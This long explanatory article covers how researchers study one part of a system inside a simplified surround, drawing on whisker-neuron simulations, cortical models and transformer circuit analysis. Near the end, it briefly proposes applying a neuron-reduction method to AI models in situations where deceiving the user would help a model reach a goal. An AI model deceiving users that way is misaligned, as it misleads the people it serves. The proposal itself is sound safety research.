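# Studying one part of a system inside a simplified model of the rest: when the surrogate surround is valid

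## What it means to isolate one part of a system

Brains and artificial neural networks consist of many parts that exchange signals. To learn how one part works, researchers usually model or preserve that part closely and replace everything else with something simpler. The part under study is the *component*, and everything outside it in the real system is the *surround*. Whatever replaces the surround in a study is the *surrogate surround*. It can be recorded activity, random noise, constant values or a simpler model. Neuroscientists use this approach to simulate nerve cells. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained AI models compute their outputs, use it on language models.

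The results depend on the stand-in. If it sends the component signals that the real system never would, the component may behave in ways it never would in the real system, and a researcher who looks only at the component may see no sign of the problem.

### Two examples

A neuron is a cell that communicates by brief electrical pulses called *spikes*, or action potentials. The number of spikes per second is its *firing rate*. A neuron receives input from other neurons, called presynaptic neurons, at junctions called synapses, most of which are on its branches, the dendrites. An active synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to spike if the synapse is excitatory, and less likely if it is inhibitory. A neuron in the cerebral cortex receives thousands of synaptic inputs per second from thousands of presynaptic cells (Bast, Fruengel and colleagues, 2024, *Network-neuron interactions underlying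 sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*).

Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026), in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins of in vivo recorded neuronal activity*, present software for studying one such neuron closely. Their main example is a cell from the part of the rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The model reproduces the branching shape of the cell's dendrites and the ion channels in their membrane. It represents each presynaptic cell far more simply, as a point neuron, which has no shape and emits spikes at rates recorded from that type of cell in living rats. The detailed neuron converts this input into spikes of its own, which the researchers compare with recordings. These spikes do not affect the point neurons.

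The other example comes from a language model, a program that computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. Most such models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. A series of *layers* updates these lists. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLPs take the residual stream as input and add their output to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. An *activation* is any number or vector that the model computes for a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

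GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed most of this behavior to 26 heads and checked this by *ablation*, replacing an activation with a value that removes its information about the current input. Zero is the simplest such value, but it gave noisy results, and later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output level. The researchers therefore used each head's average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name is in a certain position but removes which name it is. When they replaced every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of its usual lead for the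 right name over the wrong one. The MLPs still ran normally, so the surrogate replaced only part of the surround.

### Why researchers isolate

In neuroscience, the main reason for simplifying the surround is missing data. To give the whisker neuron its true input, someone would have to record the origin, location, strength and timing of every active synapse on one cell in a living animal, and no current technique can do this. Even very large simulations lack input from outside the model. The cortex model in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* contains 211,712 neurons, but most of their synapses are missing because they originate in brain regions that the model doesn't include.

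Simplifying the rest of the system also reduces computation. Bast and colleagues ran 810,000 simulated trials for each version of their detailed neuron, to cover different positions in the cortex, different whiskers and the randomness of the input. Modeling thousands of presynaptic cells in the same detail would take many times more computation.

Anyone who has a transformer's weights can read every activation, so researchers isolate one part to make the network easier to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as decomposing a network and studying its parts in isolation. It also warns that networks do not divide naturally into heads or artificial neurons, because a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore have to decide where to divide the network. *MechRL*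 (2026), which automates the search for circuits, uses heads and MLP layers as its units and treats this as a modelling choice.

Complete data also make a surrogate surround much easier to check in a transformer. In a *full-model comparison*, a researcher runs the intact model, swaps in the surrogate surround and compares the component's behaviour in the two runs. Nobody can do this with a living rat's cortex, so researchers compare the simulation with whatever recordings exist.

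### The general form

Both examples fit one scheme. Let x be the state of the component, y the state of the surround, and s the stimulus that reaches the system from outside, such as a whisker touch or a prompt. The component receives signals u from the surround and sends it signals v. From one step t to the next:

Component: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), s(t)), with output v(t) = g(x(t))

Surround: y(t+1) = h(y(t), v(t), s(t)), with output u(t) = k(y(t))

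The *interface* consists of the signals u and v and any conversion between formats, such as from a firing rate to individual spikes. For the whisker neuron, x is the voltages and channel states along the dendrites, u is the spikes that arrive at its synapses, and v is the spikes it sends out. For the transformer, t counts layers rather than milliseconds, u is what the other heads and the MLPs add to the residual stream, and v is what the 26 heads add.

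Isolating the component means keeping f and g and replacing the surround's equation. One option is to fix u at constants, as Wang and colleagues did with averages, or at a recorded sequence. A Stanford AI Lab post on causal methods for explaining AI models gives a general notation for fixing variables, in which M with the subscript Y←y is the model M with the variables Y set to the constants y. These constants can be zero, perturbed copies of the original values, or the values Y takes on another input.

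Another option is to sample u from a probability distribution. The spikes of the point neurons around the whisker neuron are sampled this way, with a probability that rises and falls after the touch as it did in the recordings. The distribution can depend on s, but it does not depend on v.

The remaining option is to compute u from v with a simpler model. The surrogate then has its own state z, much smaller than y, and updates it by z(t+1) = h′(z(t), v(t), s(t)). An example would be a network of point neurons that receives the detailed neuron's spikes and reacts to them.

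Fixing or sampling u produces an *open loop*, in which the component's output cannot affect its later input. Computing u from v produces a *closed loop*, in which it can. A transformer component can form a loop within a single pass because it often has heads in several layers. An early head changes the residual stream, middle-layer heads outside the component react to the change, and later heads inside the component receive the result. A single head has no such loop within one pass, since the layers run in order. Text generation adds a longer loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input.

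### Three questions about the interface

A comparison of the surround's equation with its replacement shows where the two can come apart. A surrogate can get single signals wrong. It can also get every signal right on its own and the combination wrong. And it can be right in both respects for the v that normally occurs, but wrong as soon as v changes. This gives three questions for any surrogate surround:

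1. Realistic values: does each input signal take values that it would take in the intact system?
2. Realistic relations: do the signals relate to one another, and develop over time, as they do in the intact system?
3. Realistic response: when the component's output changes, does its input change as it would in the intact system?

Realistic values depend on the distribution of each signal on its own, and realistic relations depend on the joint distribution of all signals over all steps. Realistic response depends on how that joint distribution changes when someone sets v to a new value. A surrogate with realistic relations must also have realistic values, but the reverse doesn't hold, and a surrogate can have both without ever responding to anything.

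*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how much the replacement values matter. Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with more than a thousand heads, picks up an arbitrary labelling rule from examples in its prompt. They kept 67 heads at the position where the model answers and replaced every other head's output there with its average over ordinary text. On prompts with rare words as labels, the intact model favoured the correct label by 1.13 nats, making it about three times as probable as the wrong one. The isolated heads favoured the wrong label by 0.79 nats. A random set of 67 heads did about as badly (0.83), as did keeping no heads (0.82), so the test could not distinguish a carefully chosen component from an arbitrary one. Gao and Gao attribute this to *off-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs that the intact system would rarely or never produce. Averages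 over ordinary text were 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than averages over prompts of the same kind. When they used the latter averages instead, the test worked, and a slightly larger set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin.

Changing the relations between inputs can cause large errors even when each input keeps its correct rate. Suppose a neuron fires only when two inputs arrive in the same millisecond, and each input is active in 10% of milliseconds. If the two are independent, they coincide in 1% of milliseconds. If they always arrive together, they coincide in 10%, and the neuron fires ten times as often. The cortex model with 211,712 neurons is exposed to this kind of error. It replaces the missing synapses with randomly fluctuating conductances, tuned to put the cells into a lifelike state. These fluctuations are independent from neuron to neuron,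 so the model lacks any input that a distant region would deliver to many neurons at once.

Timing also matters at the scale of milliseconds. In the simulations of Bast and colleagues, excitatory synapses contributed most to a spike when they were active about 4 milliseconds before it, and inhibitory synapses when they were active about 9 milliseconds before it. Averages in a transformer have a similar weakness, since each may be an ordinary value for its head even if the full set never occurs together on any real prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites a similar earlier objection, that mean ablation can remove variation the model depends on, but uses the method anyway because stricter tests proved much harder to pass.

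Evidence that the rest of a system can respond to a change in one part comes from an unexpected result in the GPT-2 work. Wang and colleagues had identified a group of heads, the Name Movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all of them at once in the full model, the lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contribute little or behave differently, had taken over the copying. Heads held at their average cannot do this. The point neurons around the whisker neuron cannot react to it either. How much that matters depends on how much of the neuron's output returns to it in the living brain, which an open-loop simulation cannot measure.

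### Validity for a condition and a question

A surrogate surround is valid for a *condition*: a stated range of stimuli, states or prompts. The usual measures have the condition built in. *Faithfulness* is the agreement between the isolated system and the original, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it for a circuit C in a model M as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

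where m is a chosen measure of performance and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The score is 1 if the circuit performs like the full model and 0 if it does no better than nothing. Every term is an average over a dataset, and so are the values that replace the ablated parts. A different dataset gives a different surrogate and a different score.

A circuit's score can change greatly with the sentences it is tested on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such scores for GPT-2 on variants of the Mary-and-John task. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The first score is already poor, so this is hardly an example of a good circuit failing on new sentences. Scores can also rise, as with a circuit found on a "filler" variant, which scored 0.18 on that variant and 0.33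 on the plain two-person sentences.

Whether a surround is adequate also depends on which component is being studied. Meulemeester and colleagues recall that an earlier surround, a single column of cortex, was enough to predict responses in layers 4 and 2. It failed for layer 5 neurons, which receive substantial input from outside the column. Their later models had to cover almost the entire whisker area.

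Even when the component and condition are fixed, a simplification can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Bast and colleagues condensed their detailed neuron model into a short formula for one condition, the touch of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat. The formula predicts well whether the neuron responds, but not how many spikes it fires. They suggest using such condensed neurons as building blocks for large network simulations, where each neuron would be part of the surround for the others. There, they should be adequate for studying the probability of a response, but would not be adequate for studying bursts of spikes, which are more frequent in awake animals.

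The widest gap is between predicting average output and predicting the effect of an intervention. The Stanford AI Lab post, citing work by Geiger and colleagues, reports that models can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and still give wrong answers when a researcher swaps internal values between inputs. Wang and colleagues deliberately built an example, a naive circuit that included the Name Movers but left out the heads that can replace them. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while their own 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But when they removed the same groups of heads from the naive circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it still had its backups. Someone relying on the naive circuit would therefore have badly overestimated the damage from removing the Name Movers. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model when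 the researchers removed groups or random sets of heads, but a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the two differed by as much as 3.09.

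## Driving a detailed neuron model with measured network activity

The whisker neuron in the first example comes from Marcel Oberlaender's group at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior in Bonn. The group has developed such simulations for about two decades and calls its software In Silico Framework.

The neuron is a pyramidal tract neuron. These neurons lie in layer 5 of the cortex's six layers and carry the cortex's output to other parts of the brain. The whisker area, or barrel cortex, has a column of tissue for each whisker, and the whisker that matches a neuron's column is its *principal whisker*. Pyramidal tract neurons also respond to many neighbouring whiskers, and do so about as early as cells in layer 4, where most sensory input enters the cortex. Experiments had led to conflicting explanations of these fast, broad responses. To decide between them, the group needed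 to know which cells supply the input that makes the neuron spike.

### Building the neuron and its inputs

Researchers first record from a neuron in an anaesthetised rat, fill it with a stain and reconstruct its branches from microscope images. Software then divides this shape into several hundred short compartments and computes the voltage in each. The model also needs the density of each type of ion channel, a pore through which charged atoms cross the membrane. These densities are hard to measure along the dendrites, so an evolutionary search tries many combinations until the model responds to injected current as real pyramidal tract neurons do in the laboratory. Very different combinations pass this test. Meulemeester and colleagues report a collection of 4.2 million such models for 12 cell shapes, each with 35 adjustable values. For their 2024 study, Bast and colleagues used seven models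 from five shapes.

The next step is to find the neuron's synapses. An anatomical model of the barrel cortex contains the cell bodies, dendrites and axons (output fibres) of the neurons there, as well as the axons that arrive from the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex. The software divides the tissue into small blocks. Another cell can form a synapse on the modelled neuron only in a block that contains parts of both, and wiring rules determine which synapses form there. This produces a list of synapses, with their positions on the dendrites and their cells of origin. Bast and colleagues placed each neuron at 81 grid points, 50 micrometres apart, in and around one column, and so obtained 81 different lists per neuron.

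Each presynaptic cell then becomes a point neuron. Before the touch, the software draws the cell's spikes from a Poisson process at the average rate for its cell type, so the chance of a spike at any moment does not depend on earlier spikes. After the touch, the chance of a spike follows a *post-stimulus time histogram*, which gives the firing of recorded cells of that type at each moment after the same kind of touch. The histograms differ by cell type and by the column's distance from the touched whisker's own column. Each spike arrives at all the cell's synapses on the detailed neuron, and each synapse transmits it with a certain probability. Two runs with the same settings therefore produce different inputs, which imitates the variation between repeated touches.

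The researchers also have to set the strength of the excitatory synapses. They give all synapses from one cell type the same strength, then simulate activating one presynaptic cell at a time and record the voltage change in the neuron's cell body. They adjust the strength until these changes resemble those that other experimenters have measured in brain slices and living animals.

### Comparing the simulation with recordings

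Meulemeester and colleagues then simulate the neuron's response to a touch and compare it with recordings. They stress that they do not adjust the model to improve the match. Tuning a model with dozens of free values could make it reproduce a response for the wrong reasons, and a good match would then be little evidence about the mechanism.

Bast and colleagues made one exception in the 2024 study, described in its methods section. The ratio of excitation to inhibition depends on where the neuron sits in the network, and the anatomical model does not guarantee a realistic balance. They therefore multiplied the inhibition that follows a touch by a factor between 0.79 and 1.56, depending on the neuron model. They chose the factors using the recorded probability of a response to the principal whisker, so agreement on that whisker is weaker evidence than agreement on the other eight.

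They compared the simulations with recordings from nine pyramidal tract neurons. For each whisker, they tested whether response probabilities were distributed differently in the simulated and recorded neurons. No difference was significant (p between 0.07 and 0.92). But with only nine recorded cells, such a test can easily miss a moderate difference.

They also compared average *receptive fields*, defined here as a neuron's probabilities of responding to each of the nine whiskers. The simulated and recorded averages had a correlation of R = 0.76 (p = 0.017). Squaring R gives 0.58, so the simulation accounts for a little over half of the variation between whiskers. This supports the surrogate surround for touching a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat, but the match is far from exact.

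### Reducing the neuron to a weighted count

A simulation with hundreds of compartments and thousands of synapses can reproduce a response without making it any easier to understand. Bast and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest rule that predicts when the detailed neuron spikes. They sorted active synapses by type (excitatory or inhibitory), by distance from the cell body in steps of 50 micrometres, and by time in steps of one millisecond. The rule adds them up with weights:

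W(t) = Σ n_E(z, t − τ) · a_E(τ) · b_E(z) + Σ n_I(z, t − τ) · a_I(τ) · b_I(z)

Here n_E(z, t − τ) is the number of excitatory synapses at distance z that were active τ milliseconds before time t, and n_I is the same for inhibitory synapses. The weights a and b depend on time and distance, and the sums run over all distances and the preceding 80 milliseconds. The time weights are positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Optimisation produced the weights that best separated moments with a spike from moments without one.

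The count alone made most of its errors just after a spike, when the neuron is less excitable. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty h that depends on the time since the last spike:

probability of a spike at t = F(W(t) − h(time since last spike))

The curve F comes from the simulations too. It gives the share of trials with a spike at each value of W.

Bast and colleagues scored the rule by the probability that a random moment with a spike has a higher count than a random moment without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. In the neuron model they used to develop the method, the count alone scored 0.949, and the count with the penalty scored 0.990. The distance weights fell to about zero at 500 micrometres, so synapses on the remote dendrites hardly mattered in this condition. Knowing which cell type each input came from did not improve the prediction.

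Across the seven neuron models, the reduced and detailed versions agreed on whether the neuron spiked at all within 25 milliseconds of the touch in an average of 90.9% of trials, with a range of 85.0% to 96.7%. Short accounts of the method often give the highest figure, rounded to 97%, as its accuracy. These percentages measure agreement with the detailed simulation, not with the animal. If the surrogate surround delivers the wrong input, both versions receive it and can agree perfectly on the wrong answer. The reduced models had a correlation of 0.77 with recorded receptive fields, almost the same as the detailed models.

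The reduced model's rule is simpler than the events in the dendrites. The upper dendrite of a pyramidal tract neuron can produce a *calcium spike*, a long-lasting electrical event that can make the cell fire several times in quick succession. In one of the detailed models, calcium spikes occurred in 18% of trials in which only the principal whisker moved. The reduced model predicted these trials about as well as the others (86% against 90%, p = 0.07). Much of its remaining error came from NMDA receptors, a type of excitatory receptor that responds non-linearly. When the researchers removed these receptors from the detailed model, the corresponding reduced model's score rose to 0.99999.

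The reduced models also made it possible to compare the effects of a neuron and its input. Moving a neuron to another position in the network changed its receptive field more than changing its shape or ion channels did. Most of the variation between cells therefore came from the surrogate surround, at least over the range of positions and neuron models in the study, so an error in the input could matter more here than an error in the neuron.

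### A prediction about layer 6

Bast and colleagues split the weighted count by cell type and found that the thalamus was a major source of input after a touch of the principal whisker but contributed little after a touch of a neighbouring one. For neighbouring whiskers, the main input came from corticocortical neurons at the border of layers 5 and 6, whose long axons run horizontally across the barrel cortex.

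In an earlier study from the same group, *Cortical Output Is Gated by Horizontally Projecting Neurons in the Deep Layers*, Egger, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) tested the importance of these cells by removing the touch-related input from one excitatory cell type at a time in the simulation. Every removal made responses less likely, but removing the layer 6 input had the largest effect on responses to neighbouring whiskers and so narrowed the receptive field. From further simulations, they predicted that silencing the layer 6 cells in one column would stop pyramidal tract neurons elsewhere from responding to that column's whisker, but not to other whiskers.

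In living rats, the researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into a column some distance from the recorded cell. The cell stopped responding to that column's whisker, as the simulation had predicted. This is stronger evidence than a match between average responses, because the data used to build the model did not include this intervention. The ModelDB entry *Sensory-evoked responses of L5 pyramidal tract neurons (Egger et al 2020)* lists those data as the anatomy of the inputs, the recorded activity of the cells that provide them, and laboratory measurements of the neuron itself.

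Muscimol acts on more than one cell type, so the conclusion about layer 6 cells in particular also relies on the injection site and the simulations. In the simulation, all other presynaptic cells kept firing as before, whereas in the rat they could react to the loss. The prediction still held, which suggests that any such reaction was too small to change this result.

In the later simulations, responses to neighbouring whiskers largely disappeared without layer 6 input, but responses to the principal whisker only became less likely. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the announcement of the study, in which the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior (2019) quoted a researcher as saying that information could not leave the cortex without the layer 6 cells.

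### Two failures caused by the surrogate surround

The single-column model failed for layer 5 neurons partly because of the data behind it. Much of what researchers know about cortical connections comes from thin slices of brain, and slicing cuts off long horizontal axons. A surrogate surround built from such data, or limited to one column, lacks the connections that were later found to drive responses to neighbouring whiskers. Adjusting the neuron model could not have supplied them. The group had to measure these connections before it could move the model's boundary outward to include them.

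The larger model correctly predicted the probability and timing of responses, but still did not predict that some responses are bursts of two or three spikes. This time the surrogate surround contained the right cells but connected some of them to the wrong places. The anatomical model placed synapses wherever axons and dendrites overlapped. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, checked this rule by labelling thalamic axons and mapping their contacts on ten pyramidal tract neurons. Overlap predicted the contacts near the cell body well, but did not predict a dense cluster on the main upper dendrite, about 100 micrometres below its branch point and close to the zone where calcium spikes start.

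They then built new simulations with the measured synapses. Pairing 68 neuron models, which covered three cell shapes, with 9,720 patterns of connections gave 660,960 combinations. The stimulus was now a puff of air that moved many whiskers at once. The researchers kept only the roughly 10% of combinations that reproduced the recorded firing rates before and after the puff. They did not select for burst frequency, yet the simulated neurons produced single spikes most often, then pairs, then triplets. The order was the same in the rats, where single spikes made up 89% of responses, pairs 8% and triplets 3%.

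When the researchers removed the direct thalamic input, the simulated neurons still responded, but with single spikes. Bursts of three spikes also needed the thalamic synapses near the branch point. Bast and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the inputs arrive. The thalamic input reaches the calcium zone early. It is too weak to start a calcium spike alone, but it brings the zone closer to threshold, so slightly later input from other cortical cells can start one.

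Keeping only the matching 10% uses the recorded firing rates, so agreement with those rates is no longer independent evidence, even though nobody tuned a value to improve the match. Other comparisons are more informative. The selected models predicted calcium spikes in about 3% of trials, compared with 18% in the single model from 2024. Imaging data from another laboratory, which the researchers had not used to build or select the models, also showed calcium signals in about 3% of trials in living animals. The researchers also activated the thalamic synapses with light in the living rats, but they describe this evidence as indirect and say that they cannot yet demonstrate the mechanism directly.

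### Agreement across many models

The group keeps so many models because very different combinations of ion channels, shapes and connections can produce the same response. A researcher with only one successful model cannot know whether its mechanism is the one in the animal. If thousands of different models all lose their bursts when the thalamic input disappears, the conclusion that the bursts need this input does not depend on any one model's details. Bast and colleagues call such agreement *model consensus*, and Meulemeester and colleagues made it the organising principle of In Silico Framework.

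Consensus between models protects against errors that vary from model to model, but not against errors they all share. Models that use the same anatomical rules and the same recorded rates have many assumptions in common. In the burst problem, for example, the earlier neuron models differed in shape and ion channels, but all received their thalamic synapses according to overlap. That rule was wrong, which a mismatch with the recordings revealed but agreement between the models could not.

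Meulemeester and colleagues treat such failures as a normal part of the method. If no model reproduces a recording, a mechanism may be missing, the data may be inadequate, or the search may have covered too few combinations. This works only when the models fail to match a recording, so a shared error that does not affect the recorded measurements would go unnoticed.

### What measured rates leave out

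The design leads to two omissions, one of which is feedback. Real pyramidal tract neurons send input to one another and to other cells in the barrel cortex, but In Silico Framework has no workflow yet for such recurrent activity. Meulemeester and colleagues think adding it is possible in principle but would require an enormous amount of computation.

The software also leaves out any relation between inputs beyond the shared time of the touch. It draws each presynaptic cell's spikes separately, so if one cell fires more than usual on a trial, this has no bearing on the others. The recordings could hardly support anything else, because the experimenters recorded identified neurons individually, which does not reveal which cells fire together.

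Real cortical cells share fluctuations. *Local and thalamic origins of correlated ongoing and sensory-evoked cortical activities* describes experiments on the same brain area in mice, in which researchers silenced the cortex with light to isolate the input from the thalamus. They found that connections within the cortex produce both the synchronised activity between touches and the variation that neighbouring cells share from one touch to the next. Separate draws leave out this kind of relation.

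Even weak relations can have a large effect when a neuron adds up many inputs. Suppose that N cells each fire with probability p in a short window, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the number that fire is

N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

With 1,000 cells and p = 0.1, an average of 100 cells fire in each window. The standard deviation is about 9.5 if the cells are independent, and about 31 if they have a correlation of only 0.01. If the number of active cells is roughly normally distributed, a neuron that needs 130 active inputs would get them in about 0.1% of windows when the cells are independent and 17% when they are correlated, even though every cell has the same rate in both cases.

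This example does not show how wrong the whisker simulations are, because the true correlations and the neuron's response to them are more complicated. Scaling inhibition in the 2024 study may have compensated for part of the error. If so, the response probability for the principal whisker would look right even though the input still varied too little.

### Estimating activity that nobody recorded

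Machine learning is another source of inputs. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroPaint, a transformer that estimates activity in brain areas that an experiment did not record. Electrode probes reach only a few areas in one animal, but different experiments cover different combinations. A model trained on recordings of areas A and B from some animals, and of B and C from others, may be able to estimate activity in C for an animal where only A and B were recorded.

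NeuroPaint trains on recordings with up to 60% of the recorded areas hidden and learns to reconstruct the activity in those areas. It represents each area by a small set of time-varying numbers called latent factors. An additional training term helps keep the structure of these representations stable across recording sessions. The method assumes that a few factors can describe most of an area's activity and that the relation between areas is consistent from animal to animal.

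Xia and colleagues tested it on artificial data and on two sets of mouse recordings, one from 20 mice making visual decisions and the other from 16 mice making movements from memory. They chose eight brain areas in each set, and each session covered three to seven of them. They withheld one recorded area per session and checked how well its estimated factors predicted its real firing rates. The factors did better than a linear prediction from the other recorded areas and better than LFADS, an established method for finding hidden patterns in neural activity.

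These estimates are useful for a surrogate surround because they follow the activity recorded on each trial. If the whole cortex is more active than usual on one trial, the estimate for a missing area can reflect this, whereas an average rate cannot. The estimates still omit any activity in the missing area that is unrelated to activity in the recorded areas.

The estimates are also much coarser than the input a detailed neuron needs. They describe an area's activity through a few factors rather than the spikes of identified cells at known synapses. To test the factors against individual neurons, Xia and colleagues had to fit another model to real spikes from the held-out area, which would be impossible for an area that nobody recorded. The mouse data are also in 10-millisecond steps, so the whisker neuron's most effective excitation and inhibition, about 4 and 9 milliseconds before a spike,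 could both fall within a single step. NeuroPaint could therefore supply slow fluctuations that many cells share, but fine timing would have to come from another source. Like recorded rates, its estimates would not change in response to the simulated neuron's output.

### Applying the reduction to AI models

One of the researchers who developed the weighted-count method has proposed using it on AI models. This would involve choosing one condition, running the full model many times under it, and searching for the smallest set of features that predicts the output. Other conditions would have their own reduced models. For AI safety, the condition might be a situation in which deceiving the user would help a model reach a goal. The researcher says that the method is untested on language models, and that some of their behaviours may be too complex for a simple description.

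The task would be easier than in neuroscience in one respect, because a reduced language model would imitate the real system, whereas the reduced neuron imitates a simulation whose inputs are themselves estimates. Finding the features would probably be harder. Each synaptic input has a time, a distance from the cell body and an excitatory or inhibitory effect, and these three properties were almost sufficient. A transformer has no equally obvious list of features. Researchers would also have to intervene on the features to find out whether the model uses them.

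## Replacing missing brain tissue with noise or simpler neurons

In the whisker simulations, the component is a single neuron, and the researchers can specify every spike that reaches it. Other researchers study how thousands of neurons in a piece of cortex work together. They model all these neurons in detail. The neurons provide some of one another's input, but the rest of that input needs a substitute.

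### Why a cut-out piece of cortex falls silent

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the part of the rat's cortex that processes touch, excluding the whisker area. The model contains 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. Many of the simulations use a smaller piece of seven neighbouring columns, the 211,712-neuron cortex model mentioned earlier.

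Isbister and colleagues' first simulations produced no activity. A neuron spikes only when its voltage rises from rest to a threshold. In a living brain, steady excitatory input, much of it from other regions, keeps many cells close to that threshold. Isbister and colleagues estimate that the full model lacks about twice as many synapses as it contains. In the seven columns, about seven synapses are missing for each one present, so a neuron there has, on average, only an eighth of its synapses. The remaining synapses can't easily start activity, because they transmit mainly when another cell in the simulated piece spikes. The model also includes occasional spontaneous releases of transmitter, but these were evidently too weak to do so.

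### A fluctuating conductance

Neurons in a laboratory dish have a similar problem, since cutting a slice of brain removes most of their input. The *point-conductance* model is a way to give it back. It combines the effect of thousands of background synapses into a fluctuating conductance at one point, the cell body. A conductance measures how easily current flows through open channels. The current also depends on the cell's voltage V:

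I(t) = g(t) · (E − V(t))

Here g is the conductance and E is the voltage at which the current stops, about 0 millivolts for excitatory synapses. An excitatory conductance raises the voltage, but it also makes the membrane leakier, so other inputs have smaller and briefer effects. Injecting a fixed current would reproduce only the rise in voltage.

Researchers can apply such a conductance to a real neuron with a *dynamic clamp*. An electrode measures the cell's voltage, a computer calculates the current that the imaginary channels would pass at that voltage, and the electrode injects it. This has to happen faster than the voltage changes. *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig* (Desai, Gray and Johnston, 2017) describes a device that costs less than 100 dollars and repeats this cycle about 100,000 times per second. One of its demonstrations uses the point-conductance model to simulate the surround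 of a living cell.

Isbister and colleagues apply a similar conductance to every neuron in their model. It follows an *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, a random process that keeps returning to its average:

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D · χ(t), with D = 2σ²/τ

The mean g₀ sets the average strength of the missing input. The first term pulls g back towards this mean, more strongly the further away it is. The second term adds white noise χ, random pushes that are independent from moment to moment. The time constant τ determines how long a fluctuation lasts. After a time τ, a deviation has on average shrunk to 37% of its original size. The spread σ is the standard deviation of g over a long period. Because D contains both σ and τ, a researcher can slow the fluctuations without making them larger.

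This noise is a reasonable imitation of input from many unrelated synapses, because each synapse opens briefly at a random time and the sum of many small independent events is roughly normally distributed. It is less suitable if the missing cells tend to fire together. It also represents only excitation, and the researchers assume that the inhibitory cells inside the piece provide enough inhibition.

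The same conductance would affect a small cell more than a large one. The researchers therefore measure each cell's input conductance at rest, G, and set

g₀ = m · G and σ = R · g₀

where m differs between groups of neurons and R is the same for all of them. They tried values of R from 0.2 to 0.4. Even at 0.4, zero lies 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the process would rarely reach negative values, which no real conductance can have.

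### Calibrating the noise

When Isbister and colleagues gave every neuron the same m and σ, some groups became highly active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. They therefore calibrated m separately for the excitatory and inhibitory cells in each layer. Layer 1 has only inhibitory cells, so this gave nine populations and, with R, ten free values.

Their targets were firing rates recorded in the whisker area of anaesthetised rats. The data did not cover the inhibitory cells of layers 1 and 6, so the researchers used the average of the inhibitory rates in other layers for these cells. Electrodes outside the cells also tend to miss neurons that rarely spike, and so overestimate the average rate by an unknown factor. To allow for this, they multiplied all nine rates by a fraction P and calibrated the model for ten values of P, from 0.1 to 1.

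The procedure is as follows:

1. Disconnect the neurons from one another and run one-second simulations with different means and spreads. This gives the firing rate that each injection produces without any help from the network.
2. Reconnect the neurons. As a first guess, assume that the connections have no effect, and choose injections that would produce the target rates in disconnected neurons.
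3. Run ten simulations of 6.5 seconds, one for each value of P, and measure the rates.
4. For each population, fit a curve C = α · exp(βU) + κ, where U is the disconnected rate and C is the connected rate.
5. Use the curve in reverse to find the U that should produce the target C, look up the matching injection from step 1, and return to step 3.

A curve with only one input works here because P sets all nine targets together. It would normally be too simple, since each population's rate in a connected network depends on all the others. The procedure needed five rounds for the first combination of settings and three for other combinations, where it started from the earlier result. The researchers also varied the concentration of calcium outside the cells, which affects how reliably synapses transmit.

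### Separating the tests from the calibration

Isbister and colleagues restrict calibration with a rule they call compartmentalization. Once data from one biological level have determined a value, the rule forbids changing it to improve results at a higher level. For example, they set synaptic strengths from recordings of connected pairs of cells and did not adjust them to make network activity realistic. They made an exception for the synapses from the thalamus onto excitatory cells in layer 5. No direct measurement was available, and they chose the strength partly from the network's response to a stimulus.

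The main comparisons had different roles:

| Measurement | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates of the nine populations without a stimulus | Calibration of the injected conductance | Close to the targets, but three inhibitory populations fired too much at the lowest values of P |
| Timing and decay of the response to a whisker movement | Choice between 72 combinations of settings | 21 combinations passed |
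| Size of this response relative to activity before it | Test | Close to the recordings for many of the 21, but slightly too strong in layer 2/3 excitatory cells and too weak in those of layers 4 and 5 |
| Effect on layer 2/3 of silencing layer 4 with light | Test, after adjusting the simulated light | Responses became weaker, as in mice |
| Effect of activating one class of inhibitory cells on responses to visual contrast | Test, after choosing the stimulus from 45 versions | Most effects matched, but another class of inhibitory cells lacked the contrast tuning found in mice |
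| Activity of the whole area with the seven-column calibration | Test | Stable at four values of P, with network-wide bursts at the fifth |

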